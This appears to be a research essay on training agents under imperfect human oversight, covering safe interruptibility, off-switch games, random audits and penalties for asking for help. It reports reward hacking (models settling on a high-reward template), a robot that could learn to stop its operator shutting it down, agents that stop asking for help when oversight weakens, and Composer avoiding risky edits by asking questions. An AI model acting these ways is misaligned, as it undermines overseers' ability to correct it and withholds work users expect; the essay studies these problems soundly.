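An imperfect reward can create new failures as well as leave old ones unfixed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models of four sizes that handle images and text, and found failures that training had created. Some models settled on a template that earned a high reward whatever the input was.

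The evaluators in both 2026 experiments were programs, which don't get tired, so the experiments didn't test the last step, in which an agent's new habits make its operator less careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its operators show signs of fatigue, but they haven't tried it. The full loop is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it from start to finish.

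### Agents that ignore interruptions

One response is to stop the agent from learning anything about interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. It could also learn to stop the operator from shutting it down.

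They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after many interruptions, it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards:

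$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Sarsa updates its value estimates using the action that actually came next. If that was a shutdown in the rain, the estimated value of going outside falls. Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken there, which is carrying a box, so the shutdown doesn't lower that estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

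The proof requires the stop button to fail at random, often at first and then less and less, because a robot that the operator stops every time it goes outside never learns how much reward it gets for carrying a box. Such failures are acceptable in a simulation but hardly in a car.

Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods among those that aren't safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. Developers use policy-gradient methods to train many language-model agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at once.

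The bigger problem for a handover is that the theory assumes the reward is correct. The warehouse robot has nothing to learn from the rain shutdowns, because its reward already describes the job. But when an operator takes over from the cursor agent, the takeover is often the only evidence that the agent was about to fail. If the agent ignores interventions, it has no reason to avoid them, but it can't learn from them as RLIF's robots did. It also still receives no penalty for failures that nobody caught.

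### Agents that are unsure what the operator wants

Another approach gives the agent a reason to seek the operator's judgement. In an *assistance game*, the agent tries to maximise what is good for a person without knowing exactly what that is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth $U$ to the human and switching off is worth 0, but the robot is unsure of $U$.

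If the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}.$$

A rational human approves good actions and blocks bad ones. With such a human, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might be either good or bad. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human would press it only to prevent something bad.

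Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth $8-4=4$ on average. A perfect judge approves only the good actions, so asking first is worth 8 on average, or 7 if a request carries a penalty of 1. The table shows the results for judges who approve every good action but fail to block some bad ones.

| Share of bad actions blocked | Value of asking, after the cost of 1 | Value of acting at once |
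|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | 4 |
| 89% | 6.6 | 4 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4 |
| 13.6% | 3.5 | 4 |

Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the person judging requests rejects dangerous commands at that rate, the agent no longer gains by asking. If requests did not reduce its reward, the agent would still do better by asking, scoring about 4.5 compared with 4. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original results depend on free human feedback.

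Making the robot less sure of itself wouldn't help here. With a judge who blocks 13.6% of bad actions, asking is better than acting only when the chance of a bad action is above 37%. But once that chance is above 33%, switching off is better than asking. With these payoffs, the robot should never ask, however unsure it is, unless the judge blocks at least 15% of bad actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly show, in general terms, that the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's value. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where this incentive should vanish and the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants does less for the human.

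The robot that stops asking is acting in its operator's interest, given how the operator judges, whereas the agent in the missing-penalty example stops asking because training never counted most of the harm. In the missing-penalty example, a request gets the operator's full attention and prevents the failure, so an agent that accounted for all the harm would ask more as monitoring declined. In the off-switch example, the request goes to the same inattentive judge. A handover is therefore safer if requests are rare and clear enough that the operator reads them. Raising the judge from 13.6% to 89% would be worth about 2.6 per action compared with acting alone, but the game doesn't include that option.

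Even an attentive judge may lack information. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether it was written for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the human knows which version the computer runs. New code crashes the old version, while old code on the new version fails to delete the files. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average payoff is 1. If it waits only with new code and runs old code without asking, the average is 1.75. So an assistant with exactly the human's goals may still act without the human's approval. It could always defer if it could tell the human everything it had seen, but Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can lead it to defer less. An operator coming back from the radio is in much the same position as the human in this example, because they know about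 the wider job but not what the agent has just observed.

### When agent and overseer both learn

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained an agent and its overseer together. At each step, a frozen policy proposes an action. The agent goes ahead or asks, and at the same time the overseer chooses to trust the agent or check. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Both receive the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and checking.

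In a simulated grid, the frozen policy had learned its route before the researchers put lava across it. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and checking. The overseer recognised lava but didn't know where the goal was, and corrected the agent by picking a safe direction at random. The violation rate, which may count runs or steps, started at about 15% and fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Asking and checking fell from about half of the steps to 28%.

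In a second experiment, two language models, one as the agent and one as its "human" overseer, learned to handle tasks with vague instructions, such as to place a first trade with no amount given. On average, the agent asked the overseer at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. This is encouraging, but no person took part, and the training program penalised unsafe actions whether or not the overseer had noticed them. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn when to ask, provided that every unsafe action is penalised.

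The size of the penalty also made the problem easier. In the grid, the penalty for an unsafe step was 250 times the combined penalty for a request and a check. When an accident was certain, asking would have given the agent a higher expected reward even if the program had recorded only one in a hundred accidents. In the missing-penalty example, the penalty for a caught failure is only five times the penalty for a request. A designer could raise it, but at a ratio of 250 the agent will also ask when the chance of an accident is half a percent.

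Overman and Bayati prove that when the human and the agent have identical rewards, the agent can't gain by acting alone at the human's expense. If each reward can differ from a shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. The guarantee therefore soon becomes too weak to rely on when the human bears costs that the agent's reward leaves out.

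### Random audits

Mitchell and colleagues would accept training on people's approvals only if someone checks those approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. One way is to pick some unreviewed actions at random and examine them carefully afterwards.

Take the operator who catches 30% of failures. Uncaught failures make up 7% of the agent's actions and cost 3.5 per action on average. If auditors examine 5% of all actions, they find only one in twenty of these failures. The training program can make up for this by dividing the penalty by the audit rate, so that each one found costs $50/0.05 = 1{,}000$. The average penalty is then

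$$0.07 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 3.5,$$

which is what was missing. Acting now has a recorded cost of 3.65, and the agent learns to ask.

Rare audits make learning noisy. The agent gets the penalty of 1,000 about once in 286 actions and no penalty from audits the rest of the time. Estimating the average penalty to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 14,000 actions, compared with 650 if auditors examine every action. The number of audits is nearly the same, at about 700 and 650, but with rare audits the agent acts on a bad policy for about twenty times as long.

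Designers may cap such large penalties to keep the training stable. A cap of 200 would reduce the recorded cost of acting to 0.85, below the cost of asking, and the original problem would return.

Without audits, a designer could raise the penalty for the failures that the operator catches. The right penalty is 17.5 at a catch rate of 80% and about 122 at 30%, so somebody has to keep measuring the catch rate, for example with planted errors. If the penalty is set at 17.5 and the catch rate then drops to 30%, the recorded loss from acting is about 0.5 and the agent again stops asking for help.

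*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) tests a related correction. An AI model judged whether an agent had completed tasks on a computer, and the researchers adjusted its verdicts for its estimated error rates. In all six comparisons, agents trained on the adjusted rewards scored 0.014 to 0.085 higher than agents trained on the raw ones, which scored 0.13 to 0.42. The paper warns that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and meets new situations, and that capping the adjusted rewards may be necessary when they become unstable.

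All of these corrections assume that every kind of failure has some chance of being found. If neither the operator nor the auditors can recognise a certain defect, its recorded penalty is zero, and scaling up the penalty leaves it at zero.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some failures are eventually noticed, such as when a program crashes or a customer asks about a missing refund. Penalizing the agent for these outcomes doesn't require anyone to have been paying attention when it acted.

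*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, does this over short periods. It penalises the steps just before an intervention, the last one most heavily. It does so only for the first few interventions in each attempt, so that these penalties don't outweigh the reward for the task. It also adds a penalty at the end of a failed attempt, so a mistake that the operator overlooks can still lower the reward if it ruins the attempt.

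The longer a harm takes to appear, the harder it is to know which action caused it. If a defect in code that Composer wrote were found a week later, Cursor would have replaced Composer with a newer version more than thirty times by then. Cursor can check sooner whether users keep the agent's edits, but people also keep code they never read. Some harm, such as a small leak of private data, may never be discovered.

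A reward for distant outcomes can also encourage long plans that nobody has reviewed, including ones that affect the later check. A method called MONA avoids this by training the agent only on an overseer's approval of each step and leaving the overseer to think ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in a small simulation with a learned, imperfect one and found a trade-off between safety and capability. So this method also depends on how good the overseer is.

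### Limiting the risk that nobody reviews

A gate can also limit how much unreviewed risk the agent takes on, whatever its reward has taught it. Suppose the gate caps the expected loss from uncaught failures at 10 per shift, and each uncaught failure causes a loss of 50. If 10% of the agent's actions fail and the operator catches 30% of those failures, each action taken without asking for help adds 3.5 to the expected loss, so the agent can take two before it has to ask. If training reduces the failure rate to 1%, each action adds 0.35 and the agent can take 28. This number rises as the agent becomes more reliable and falls if the operator checks less.

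Overman and Bayati consider the strictest version, in which the limit is zero. They show that if at least one combination of policies avoids all unsafe actions, one such combination does so with the least asking and checking. To use this result, a designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe in each situation.

A looser limit is most vulnerable to errors in the estimate of risk. The reviewing agent that estimated GPT-5.2-Codex's chance of success at 73%, when it was actually 35%, would have let through about 2.4 times as much risk as the limit allowed. The gate should therefore use failure rates measured in tests. A fixed limit also causes a burst of requests once the agent has used it up. These requests may be about harmless actions and come at the end of a long shift, when the operator is least likely to read them. Reserving part of the limit for each hour would spread the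 requests out.

### Not charging for justified requests

Letting the agent ask for help without a penalty, which might seem the simplest change, can teach it to avoid risky work. Cursor saw this happen with Composer, whose reward came partly from the edits it made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

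Charging only for needless requests would avoid this. *PACT* (2026) comes close to it with a robot assistant that decides whether to ask about a person's goals. The robot gets 1 for correctly staying silent, −1 for wrongly staying silent, $1-c$ for a necessary question and $-c$ for an unnecessary one. A daily limit on questions applies as well. If a question is necessary with probability $n$, asking has the higher expected reward when

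$$n > \frac{1+c}{3}.$$

At $c = 0.1$, the robot should ask when $n$ is above 37%. Removing the penalty for asking necessary questions would lower this threshold only to 35%, so the exemption makes little difference when $c$ is this small. The threshold depends mostly on the penalty for wrongly staying silent.

That penalty is also the one most likely to be left out when the robot is in use. If people notice only 30% of the cases in which the robot should have asked for help, and the program scores the rest as if the robot was right not to ask, the threshold rises from 37% to 69%.

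Trinh and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the facts themselves, so their program could always identify which questions were justified. They also withheld the final bonus from an agent that hadn't asked about any missing fact, to prevent it from learning never to ask. As written, this rule changes nothing, because the bonus is the share of missing facts found, which is already zero for such an agent.

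Outside a benchmark, somebody has to decide which of the agent's requests for help were justified. An operator who judges them while retuning a radio may mark every interruption as needless, and the agent would then learn to stop asking. Auditors could instead judge a random sample later, when they know how the action turned out and aren't busy with another task.
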